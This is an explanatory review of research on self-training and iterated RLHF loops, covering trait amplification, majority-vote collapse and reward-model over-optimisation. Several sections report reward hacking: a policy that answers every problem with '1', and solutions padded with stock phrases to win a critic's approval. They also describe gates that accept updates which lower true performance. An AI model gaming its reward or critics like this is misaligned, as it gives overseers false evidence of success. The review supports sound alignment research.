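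In the first set of experiments, each cycle trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the previous model's replies. Traits mostly held steady or faded, and the cases where they grew were sensitive to small changes. The lucky trait grew in one configuration with 24 seed examples but decayed to almost nothing with 26. When the researchers reran configurations that had shown amplification, changing only the random choices in later cycles, it recurred in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained the seeded model, it recurred in one of 170. Training on free-form documents instead of replies produced 12 cases of amplification in 270 runs. Many of the amplified models also degenerated, in one case into strings of lucky emojis.

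DPO, by contrast, amplified some traits. In each cycle, the accepted responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, and training continued from the latest model's weights. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the lucky and bliss traits grew strongly across a wide range of settings, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. The models generally stayed coherent, though their sentences became shorter. The amplification mostly disappeared when each cycle started from the original model.

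Roe and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each method trains the model to do. Imitation trains it to copy, and copies lose detail. Their DPO pairs train the model to move further from the original in the direction it has already gone, and these moves accumulate because training continues from the latest weights. The reference model also resets at the start of every cycle, which returns the margin on each pair to zero and the DPO update to full strength. Continuing from the latest weights wasn't enough on its own to cause the effect. The researchers found no significant amplification when they trained one model on its own documents without ever restarting it.

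These experiments have no critic. The latest model's response always wins, which simulates users who always prefer the newest version. In a self-rewarding loop, both responses come from the current model, and the labels reinforce a trait only if the critic favours it. The study also measured personality and style, with 12 test prompts per trait and at most a few hundred DPO pairs per cycle in most runs, so it can't show how often a critic's factual errors would grow. But traits were amplified when the experiments combined preference pairs with continued training, and self-rewarding loops usually combine the two, as plain self-rewarding does in *CREAM*.

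The researchers recommend limiting how many DPO cycles build on one another and restarting from the original model. In a self-labelling loop, restarting would discard the habits the policy had learned. But if the latest critic still supplied the labels, they would remain uncorrected, and the restarted policy would learn the critic's bias again from the new pairs.

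## Can a loop's own score rise while its success at the task falls?

A loop's own score can rise while its success at the task falls, and tasks with known answers show this most clearly. Researchers let the model train on a score it generates itself and use the answers only to measure accuracy. *CREAM* found the six-round decline this way. Several later experiments also recorded the loop's own score throughout training, so they show when it diverges from accuracy.

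### Rewarding the most common answer

The simplest score of this kind needs no judge. The model answers the same question many times, and a response earns 1 if its final answer matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't:

$$r(x, y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a(y_i) = \hat{a}(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a(y_i)$ is the final answer in response $y_i$, and $\hat{a}(x)$ is the most common answer among all responses to question $x$. This is the majority-vote reward. Responses that give the most common answer count as accepted and the rest as rejected. Because the votes come from the policy, the labels can change whenever the policy does.

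The reward helps at first because a model's most common answer is usually right more often than a single answer. Suppose single answers to 100 questions are right 60% of the time, while the majority answer is right on 70 of them. The table shows one such case, before training and after the model has learned to give its original majority answer every time.

| | Majority right (70 questions) | Majority wrong (30 questions) | All 100 |
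|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, before | 80% | 13% | 60% |
| Correct responses, after | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Average reward, before | 80% | 50% | 71% |
| Average reward, after | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards that match the truth, before | 100% | 37% | 81% |
| Rewards that match the truth, after | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Accuracy rises by ten points and the reward by 29. Every response then earns full reward, so training provides no further signal. Accuracy could exceed 70%, because what the model learns on one question can change the vote on another, but the reward doesn't favour changes towards the correct answer.

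The last two rows show a less obvious loss. When the majority answer is wrong, a response with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0, but this happens less often as the wrong answers converge. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on competition mathematics with TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a majority-vote method. The majority answer stayed right on about 70% of questions, while the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%. On questions where the majority was wrong, the share fell from roughly five in six to one in three.

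### The same answer to every question

A model can earn full reward by giving the same answer every time, even if that differs from its original majority answer. On questions it has never seen, the easiest way to do this is to give a fixed answer regardless of the question.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed a loop's own score rise while its success at the task fell. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority-vote reward on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past years of AIME, an American competition, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection. At each step the model wrote 32 responses to each of 16 problems, and the responses were labelled by majority vote. They tested accuracy on three other sets of competition problems and ran the same training with true answers for comparison.

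At its best, the self-trained model was about twice as accurate as the original model, whichever training set it used. When trained on MATH or AIME, it matched the model trained on true answers. When trained on DAPO, it matched that model at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of that model's final accuracy, and then collapsed. The peak came around the middle of the first pass through DAPO, which takes nearly 1,100 steps, so repeated exposure to the same problems can't explain the decline.

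As accuracy fell, the self-reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. By step 1,200 the model answered every problem with a few incoherent tokens followed by a final answer of 1. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy for the reward, which does not measure whether the answer fits the question. The training included a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001.

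This collapse involves drift as well as exploitation. For a problem whose answer is 12, the early vote might accept 12 and reject 1, while the late vote might do the reverse. The researchers removed the drift by having the original model vote once on every problem, then training against those stored labels. A policy that always answers 1 then earns a reward only where the stored answer is 1. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to that of the loop with fresh votes. Updating the labels therefore brought little benefit, unlike updating ECHO's critic, which learned from official task scores.

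Choosing easier problems also helped. The researchers kept only a third of DAPO, selecting either the problems the original model most often got right or, without using any answers, those on which the largest share of its responses agreed. Neither version collapsed in three passes, and both reached about the same accuracy as training on all of DAPO with true answers. The self-reward soon approached 0.9, which left little to gain by exploiting it. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might still end in collapse. On MATH, the same 7B model was stable at first but collapsed when training continued beyond two passes. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, was also stable on MATH and collapsed on DAPO.

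The simplest remedy was to stop training before accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, and 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, was enough to find that step. This method still requires some known answers, even though they aren't used in training.

### Persuading a critic to say yes

Voting requires answers that match exactly. A critic that reads the whole solution can assess a wider range of work, but the policy can learn to raise the critic's score without solving more problems correctly. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, asked a critic one fixed question about every solution: "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the critic gave to "Yes". In their main experiment, the critic was the policy itself, with its latest weights.

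The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems used in several of the experiments above. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, and across six runs it stayed close to that of a model rewarded for correct answers. When they continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply.

By then the solutions had become formulaic. Some included the phrase "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and others repeated the final answer over and over. In one problem, a customer's order comes to $15 and the minimum for free delivery is $18, so the customer must spend $3 more. The model gave 12 as the answer before any working, gave the order's total as $18, and then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

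This failure doesn't require the critic to drift. A critic that shares the policy's weights could have drifted, but accuracy also peaked and then declined with frozen critics based on two other small models, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3. The policy must have exploited weaknesses those critics had from the start.

Combining critics didn't solve the problem either. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the rewards from the policy itself and three frozen models from different developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found wrong solutions that most of the critics approved. This is a reason for caution about using several model families as a safeguard, although the models were fairly small and none had been trained as a judge.

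Giving the critic a few known answers worked much better. For 10% of the training problems, the researchers put the correct answer in the critic's prompt before asking whether the solution was right, and accuracy stayed stable through the extended training. With 1%, or about one problem in each batch of 96, accuracy declined only slightly.

The logarithm in the reward may partly explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose a stock phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% on problems where the critic can't see the answer. The reward rises by about 0.10. If the critic can see the answer and gives "Yes" a probability of only 0.1%, the reward is −6.9, compared with almost zero for a correct solution. One such penalty offsets about seventy of the small gains. A reward of 0 or 1 would not weight rare checks so heavily, so the 1% figure may not carry over to other methods. The figure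 also comes from one model on one task, and the experiment can't rule out a later collapse.

It also matters where the known answers are used. In another experiment, the researchers showed the policy the correct answer during training and substituted a random one at test time. Both the model trained with the correctness question and the model rewarded for true answers learned to argue for whatever answer they received. Asking the critic whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, right or wrong, prevented most of this. The model trained with that question solved over 80% of the problems despite the misleading answers.

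### Keeping other answers alive

Once a policy gives only one answer, a better critic can't help, because no correct response is left to accept. Researchers therefore add exploration, which is any term in the reward or the loss that keeps the policy producing several answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how strong that term has to be.

They treat the policy on a single question as a set of probabilities, $p_1$ to $p_n$, one for each possible answer. The reward for an answer is the chance that another response agrees with it, which is just its probability. Under one standard form of gradient training, natural policy gradient, any two answers then move apart according to

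$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i - p_j$$

The more common answer extends its lead over the less common one, and does so faster as the lead grows. The same happens with the log-probability reward that Fu and colleagues analysed.

Now add a pull of strength $c$ towards giving every answer equal probability. When the leading answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally, the two forces balance if

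$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\, M(1-M)$$

With ten possible answers, the policy ends up committed to one answer if $c$ is below 0.10, and spreads out evenly wherever it starts if $c$ is above 0.28. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting point. At $c = 0.2$, for example, the formula has solutions near 24% and 76%. A leading answer that starts below 24% loses its lead, and one that starts above 24% settles near 76%. Collapse is therefore easiest to prevent early in training.

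Hwang and Hwang also proved that exploration can't correct a wrong majority if it treats all answers alike. Such exploration can slow or stop the growth of the most common answer, but it never changes the order of the answers. If the model's usual answer to the train question is 70 minutes, ranking 90 above 70 requires information that distinguishes the two, such as a verifier's verdict. The proof covers only one question at a time. In their language-model experiments, training on many questions at once sometimes changed which answer was most common.

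In their largest test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps on 128 problems from MATH. They used the known answers to choose the problems so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. The exploration term rewarded rare answers by giving each response a bonus of $-c\log s$, where $s$ is the share of responses in the group with the same answer. For groups of eight responses, the theory predicts that the bonus will prevent collapse once $c$ exceeds 0.51.

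The bonus did so at 0.6, but only when it was added before the training algorithm, GRPO, divided reward differences by their standard deviation within each group. By the end, at most 2% of the problems the researchers tracked had collapsed onto one answer, compared with 62% to 77% when the same bonus was added after the division, which was about as many as with no bonus. As a group approaches agreement, its standard deviation shrinks, so the division magnifies the majority reward but not a bonus added afterwards.

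| | Untrained | Majority vote | Majority vote with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single response | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 responses correct | – | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy of a separate reward model's pick from 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The first row fits the earlier arithmetic. The majority answer was correct for half the problems at the start, and training towards it brought the accuracy of single responses to just under 50%. But a separate reward model picked a correct answer more often from the untrained model's responses than from those of either trained model. The bonus preserved correct answers without making them more common, so the loop gained little without a separate way to choose among the responses.

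### Filtering the questions

In self-play, the model also writes the questions, which gives a loop another way to go wrong. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the reward from that of the filter that admits questions to the training set. For up to 700 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote short Python programs as proposer and predicted what they would print as solver. The filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times.

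The solver was rewarded either for matching the true output or according to the share of its 16 responses that agreed. The proposer earned more for programs the solver got wrong, judged either by the true output or by the output the proposer had claimed. The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

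| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| True outputs | True outputs | On | 71% | 61% |
| True outputs | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Claimed outputs | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| True outputs | True outputs | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Claimed outputs | True outputs | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| True outputs | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
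| Claimed outputs | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter on, a solver trained without true outputs did nearly as well as one trained with them. With the filter off and agreement as the reward, the solver's average reward in Python exceeded its true accuracy by almost the maximum possible amount within about 200 steps. Without the filter, the Python runs also failed when rewards were based on true outputs, because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things like the order in which Python happens to store a set. The supposedly true output was therefore partly arbitrary.

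Pu and colleagues conclude that the stability of self-play depends on the filter, not the reward. The Python results support this, but the results in the tiny language complicate it. Without the filter there, rewarding true outputs kept accuracy close to the untrained model's, while rewarding agreement brought it well below. The filter also provides outside evidence, since an interpreter has executed every program it admits. Well-formed questions don't always prevent collapse, since the majority-vote reward led to it on the DAPO problems, which all had definite answers.

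The researchers also let a fraction of the failed programs through the filter, using agreement as the reward. When 5% got through, the gap between the solver's self-reward and its accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy fell only slightly, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% got through, but dropped to 0.4% at 40%. A broader average over several kinds of test was 32.9% at the 40% level, slightly above its starting value, so anyone watching only the average would have missed the collapse.

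### Training a verifier on the vote

Pan and colleagues tried to build a filter that needs neither an interpreter nor known answers. In CoVerRL, one model both solves problems and verifies solutions, and each step trains it in both roles.

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The model checks up to eight of the solutions that reach this answer. If half or more of the checks fail, it drops the problem.
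3. It also checks a solution that reaches the least common answer, the same number of times.
4. Where a check reports an error, the model writes six revised solutions.
5. Solutions earn a reward for matching the majority answer. Checks earn a reward for calling the majority answer correct and the least common answer incorrect.

A verifier trained on majority votes can still correct a wrong vote because it learns from many problems. If the majority is right on most of them, the verifier can learn what sound reasoning looks like and recognise unsound reasoning behind a wrong majority elsewhere. This depends on the mistakes varying from problem to problem. If the majority always preferred neatly presented working, the verifier would learn to prefer it too.

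The researchers trained three models on MATH for two passes and compared them with TTRL. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and one in science, after the model had a chance to check and revise its answer.

| | Untrained | Majority vote | CoVerRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.1% | 33.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.0% | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 41.1% | 45.8% |

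The advantage over majority voting was 2.7 to 3.8 points on first attempts alone, so a good part of the gain came from better checking and revision at test time. For the 1.7B model, more than 90% of rewards were correct throughout training, and label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%.

Some of that rise reflects dropping hard problems. By the end, the verifier rejected nearly half of the wrong solutions and about 5% of the correct ones. If the majority answer were correct on 70 of 100 problems, those rates would leave about 67 correct labels and 15 wrong ones, making 82% of the labels correct. To reach 88%, about 79% of the majority answers would have to be correct before filtering. This rough calculation suggests that the model did get better at the problems, and that the verifier still accepted about half of its wrong majority answers.

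Updating the verifier was essential. With a frozen verifier, the 1.7B model averaged 33.5%, barely better than majority voting without a verifier. When the verifier was trained but not used to filter problems, the model averaged 36.8%. So the filter, which is meant to help the model escape a wrong consensus, accounts for about a third of the total gain. Learning to check and revise seems to account for much of the rest.

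The method failed badly in a variant without equal numbers of positive and negative checks. The verifier learned to reject every solution, and the Llama model's accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero. That variant also used a different training algorithm, so the imbalance may not be the only cause.

Pan and colleagues present CoVerRL as a way out of the consensus trap, and its rewards do stay accurate for longer. But their runs stopped at two passes, and Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed on MATH only when training went past that point. A longer run on DAPO would be a harder test.

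### Levelling off below the truth

Loops that train on preference pairs for only a few rounds tend to stall rather than collapse. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how far short these loops stop. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. Each puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

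The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and then judged each solution several times. A solution was labeled correct or incorrect only if a large enough share of the verdicts agreed. The model was then trained with DPO on pairs of solutions, one labeled correct and one labeled incorrect. In a second version, the model revised solutions it had judged incorrect, and each revision it judged correct was paired with the original. The comparison runs used true answers to label the solutions. Training puzzles had two or three people, and test puzzles had up to eight.

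| Gemma 3 model | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.8% | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| Own verdicts | 8.4% | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| Own verdicts with revision | 7.8% | 42.2% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 12.5% | 46.6% | 53.6% |

The 1B model judged answers too poorly to teach itself much, while the 12B model's own verdicts were almost as useful as the true answers. This suggests that the gap between a model's verdicts and the true answers may shrink further in stronger models, at least on puzzles of this kind. The self-labelled results are slightly flattering, though, because the row for the model's own verdicts shows the best of four agreement thresholds, and the researchers chose the form of revision that worked best of several they tried.

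Each additional round helped the 4B model less. Its best accuracy was 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. In the third round, three of the four thresholds lowered the model's accuracy, so a developer without known answers to test against might easily have chosen a setting that made it worse. Using true answers instead of self-labelling in the second round brought accuracy to 53.2%. Moving on to harder puzzles in the second stage raised the self-labelled result to 44.8%, compared with 53.3% when that stage used true answers.

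Qi and colleagues also found that the chance of at least one correct solution in 32 attempts hardly changed. Like majority voting, the loop mostly made the model produce its better answers more often. When the loop used a broad set of reasoning prompts, many without checkable answers, the 4B model gained only 1.6 points on a test set from MATH and lost 0.2 on GSM8K. The researchers suspect that the model's verdicts were less reliable on open-ended problems, but the change of prompts could also be responsible.

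### Updates that pass every test and lose ground

Even a critic that makes no mistakes about its own score can approve a steady decline in success at the task. Moser and colleagues proved this for a score with a time limit, which many benchmarks use. Suppose there are four tasks, and a gate accepts an update only if the new program solves more of them within the limit. The true score counts every task the program eventually solves.

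| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | Slow, correct | Slow, correct | Slow, correct | Slow, correct | 0 | 4 |
| After update 1 | Fast, correct | Slow, correct | Slow, correct | Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| After update 2 | Fast, correct | Fast, correct | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 2 |

Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another that was too slow to count. The gate registers a gain of one point and no loss from each update, so it accepts both, and the program ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start. The construction extends to any even number of tasks. With 100 tasks, the timed score would rise from 0 to 50 while the true score fell from 100 to 50.

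In the example, the gate measures the timed score perfectly and there is no attempt to deceive it. The updates improve that score while worsening something the gate doesn't measure. The proof shows that this can happen but not how often it does, and a real update that speeds up one task might well speed up others too.

Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for each update and occasionally repeating the tests with a longer one. In the example, a long enough limit would reveal the loss after the first update, when the true score drops from 4 to 3. But the same construction can hide a loss under any fixed limit that leaves time to answer. It is still unknown how quickly the loss could grow if updates adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

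## Does retraining the reward model on new outside labels prevent over-optimisation?

Most of the loops that collapsed in the experiments above had no outside check on wrong labels. Iterated RLHF collects new outside labels every round and fits a new reward model to them. This reduces over-optimisation a good deal but didn't remove it within the four rounds that Wolf and colleagues ran in the first systematic study of the question.

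The practice is older than that study and is now routine. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production systems rarely run the RLHF pipeline just once, and they keep updating the preference data and reward models.

### Early evidence from human labellers

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. The two style tasks were continuing a book passage in a happy tone and continuing one with vivid physical description. The other two were summarising Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers saw four responses at a time and picked the best.

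In the offline version, labellers judged only the original model's responses, and the reward model stayed fixed. In the online version, they judged the current policy's responses throughout training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. Each retraining started from the original language model and used every label collected so far. Labels came in fastest at the start, so about three-quarters of the retraining happened in the first half of the run.

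For the style tasks, retraining made almost no difference. With 5,000 labels each, the online model won 50% of comparisons on happy continuations and 52% on descriptive ones. The researchers suggest that these tasks may need very little data. For summaries, with 60,000 labels each, the online model won 64% on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts, which doesn't match its results table. The summary results are also noisy, since the Reddit model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

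Ziegler and colleagues also found online labelling hard to run. A bug in any one part stopped the whole system, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model had sometimes already trained on that person's answers. They recommended instead labelling a batch of responses, training the reward model, freezing it while the policy trains, and then labelling another batch.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic retrained their reward models on new human comparisons about once a week, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. They did this because their reward models became less reliable at high scores. To measure the problem, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. The two reward models gave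 the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used to train the policy gave it higher scores than the other.

Bai and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of labelled examples among high-scoring responses. The best current policy writes such responses, so each week they had crowdworkers compare its responses, mixed the new comparisons with the old, and trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they showed crowdworkers responses from several versions of the policy at the same time.

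"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports a controlled experiment that is still some of the best evidence that the source of the labels matters as well as the number. The experiment compared two policies trained with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came almost entirely from early models. The other took a third of its comparisons from those models, a third from responses that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and a third from policies that were retrained weekly. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

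Even with weekly labels, however, the reward model predicted higher ratings than crowdworkers gave the policies, though those ratings did improve during training. The comparisons were also getting harder. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out pairs from the early models and 67% of pairs from the weekly policies.

### Where the gold reward peaks

To say whether retraining prevents over-optimisation, researchers need to know what happens without it. Gao and colleagues measured this with their fixed gold model and found that, under reinforcement learning, the gold reward follows a simple curve:

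$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

Here $d$ is the policy's distance from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty.) The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

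$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \beta d^{*}$$

The gold reward is back where it started at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. With invented values of 0.3 for $\alpha$ and 0.1 for $\beta$, the curve looks like this:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.65 |
| 7.4 (peak) | 55 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.62 |
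| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |
| 30 | 900 | −1.20 |

In their experiments, $\alpha$ stayed about the same for reward models of every size, while $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew, so a larger reward model gives a higher peak at a larger $d$. When the reward model instead picks the best of $n$ responses from the policy, the curve becomes $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

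Gao and colleagues then worked out what the curve implies for retraining. Suppose that $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, with a new reward model every time. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

so retraining adds $\beta d \log k$. In the example, splitting the distance of 7.4 into four rounds raises the gold reward from 0.74 to 1.76. If each round instead ran to its own peak, every round would add another 0.74, with no sign of diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues didn't test the prediction, and they expected it to fail once the rounds became short enough.

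The formula also implies that retraining doesn't remove all of the loss, because $\alpha$ doesn't change. Part of any reward model's score is noise, so training a policy to score highly partly favours outputs whose noise happens to raise their score. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, and is independent of it, only half of any rise in the score is a rise in true quality. But Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in the gold reward mostly to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, a problem that new labels can reduce.

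### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues tested iterated RLHF directly. Their policy was a small open model, Pythia 410M, fine-tuned on example answers. Most of the reward models had 70 million parameters, and some had 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the preference labels in place of humans.

In each round, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these labels and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. The KL penalty was so weak that a divergence of 200 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) reduced the reward by only 0.02 points, which left the policy largely free to over-optimise. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every configuration, and scored the policy on 2,000 unseen prompts every 300 steps.

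Wolf and colleagues compared options for three decisions about what to carry over from one round of such a loop to the next.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Which labels train the new reward model | The latest round's only; all rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds, the same size as one round |
| Which reward model scores the policy | The latest; the average score of all so far; the lowest score from any of them; a single model with averaged weights |
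| Where the policy starts | The latest policy; a point between that policy and its own starting point; the original fine-tuned model |

When the researchers pooled the labels and restarted from the original model each time, the gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed each round. The policy also reached a higher gold score at the same KL divergence. The improvements shrank as the gap closed, and in most configurations they had largely levelled off after three rounds. A small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth round in every configuration.

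### More labels or newer ones?

Pooling all the labels worked best. Its advantage was already visible in round two and was clearest at KL divergences between 50 and 200 nats. Past about 200 nats, the round-one policy's gold score collapsed below zero. By round four, the gold score stayed positive with all three ways of choosing labels.

This comparison helps separate two possible benefits of retraining, having more labels and having labels on newer responses. In round four, the reward model trained only on the latest labels used 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in round one, yet the policy did much better against it. The number of labels can't explain that, so the newer responses must have helped, though this configuration had only four seeds. Pooling labels across rounds gave the reward model 4,000 comparisons by round four and helped further, so the number of labels probably matters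 too.

The study has no reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons that all came from the original policy, so we can't tell how much of the pooled result depended on labelling in four rounds instead of one large one. This matters because Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. They used different models, so the threshold may not apply here. If it does, the round-one reward model was unusually poor, and almost any additional data would have looked impressive. Bai and colleagues' experiment is a better test because its datasets were the same size, and its results favour newer responses.

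*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives some theoretical support for both benefits by deriving a bound on the error of RLHF. In this bound, more labels improve the reward model's fit to its training data, while labels closer to the current policy reduce the mismatch between that data and the policy's outputs. The bound doesn't show how to divide a labelling budget between the two. Pooling old and new labels already provides some of each benefit, and *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) includes pooling in its definition of iterated RLHF. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) used pooled labels from GPT-4.1 and restarted the policy each round, and found that this curbed the growth of a bias but lowered the policy's win rate.

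The flattening after round three has at least two explanations: the reward model had nearly matched the gold model, leaving less to fix, or each extra label adds less than the one before. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gold reward rose with the square root of the logarithm of that number. On that curve, the second thousand comparisons bring 51% of the gain from going from 1,000 to 4,000, the third thousand 29% and the fourth 20%. Gains would therefore shrink in much the same way even if every label came from the original policy.

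That doesn't settle the question, because Aouad and colleagues drew all their responses from one fixed policy. Their proof also assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. Iterated RLHF violates this assumption by design, since each round's pairs come from a policy that earlier labels have shaped. Labels chosen this way might be more useful than the curve suggests, but Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

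### Keeping old reward models

Pooling makes the reward model's training set grow every round. Combining the reward models from earlier rounds is another way to keep what they learned, and it might take less compute. With the 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores did no better than using the latest model alone, and averaging their weights helped only slightly, at intermediate KL divergences.

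But with the larger reward models, which had 160 million parameters, using the average or lowest score came close to matching pooling by round four. The larger models were also better in general, as Gao and colleagues' curve would predict. Both sizes are tiny by current standards, so the ranking of these methods could easily change again with scale. Using the average or lowest score also requires running every past reward model during policy training.

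### Where the policy restarts

Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice, and continuing from the latest policy was the worst. The continued policy over-optimised in rounds one and two and never recovered. Its mean gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, even though the reward model kept receiving correct labels. When the researchers trained reward models on labels sampled in the same way but restarted the policy each round, the policy improved every time.

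A better reward model doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already gone wrong. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied after long optimisation, which Hwang and Hwang's exploration bonus was meant to prevent.

The compromise was to start part of the way back, by interpolating between the weights of the latest policy and those it had started the round with:

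$$\pi_k^{\mathrm{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\mathrm{init}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}$$

Setting $\eta$ to 1 continues from the latest policy, while smaller values undo some of the last round's training. With smaller values, results improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but the seeds that had over-optimised badly didn't recover. This method never outperformed a full restart within four rounds. The researchers suspect it might with more rounds. That is possible, because a full restart discards useful training as well as harmful training.

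These results don't fit Gao and colleagues' prediction very well. Their formula assumes that distances add up across rounds, as they do when each round continues from the previous round's policy, and that arrangement failed here. But this was not quite a fair test, because the largest gains the formula predicts require each round to stop near its peak, and Wolf and colleagues ran every round for the full 6,000 steps. They recommend stopping early if training doesn't restart from the original model.

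Restarting the policy works here because the reward model retains what it learned in earlier rounds. Its training labels correctly mark the policy's past mistakes, so the restarted policy can avoid them without making them first. A restart would lose this advantage if the labels were self-made.

### Comparing whole distributions of scores

The average gap between proxy and gold scores can hide trouble among the highest-scoring responses, and those have the most influence on the policy. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full spread of scores. They first rescaled each reward model's scores to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that a difference in units wouldn't count. They then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard statistic for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution:

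$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[k(r,r')\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k(s,s')\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(r,s)\big]$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are proxy scores and $s$ and $s'$ are gold scores, all drawn at random. The function $k$ measures how close two scores are, and it equals 1 when they are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the proxy and gold distributions match, a proxy score is on average as close to a gold score as to another proxy score, and the terms cancel. If the proxy gives a cluster of very high scores that the gold model doesn't, the terms no longer cancel and the MMD is positive.

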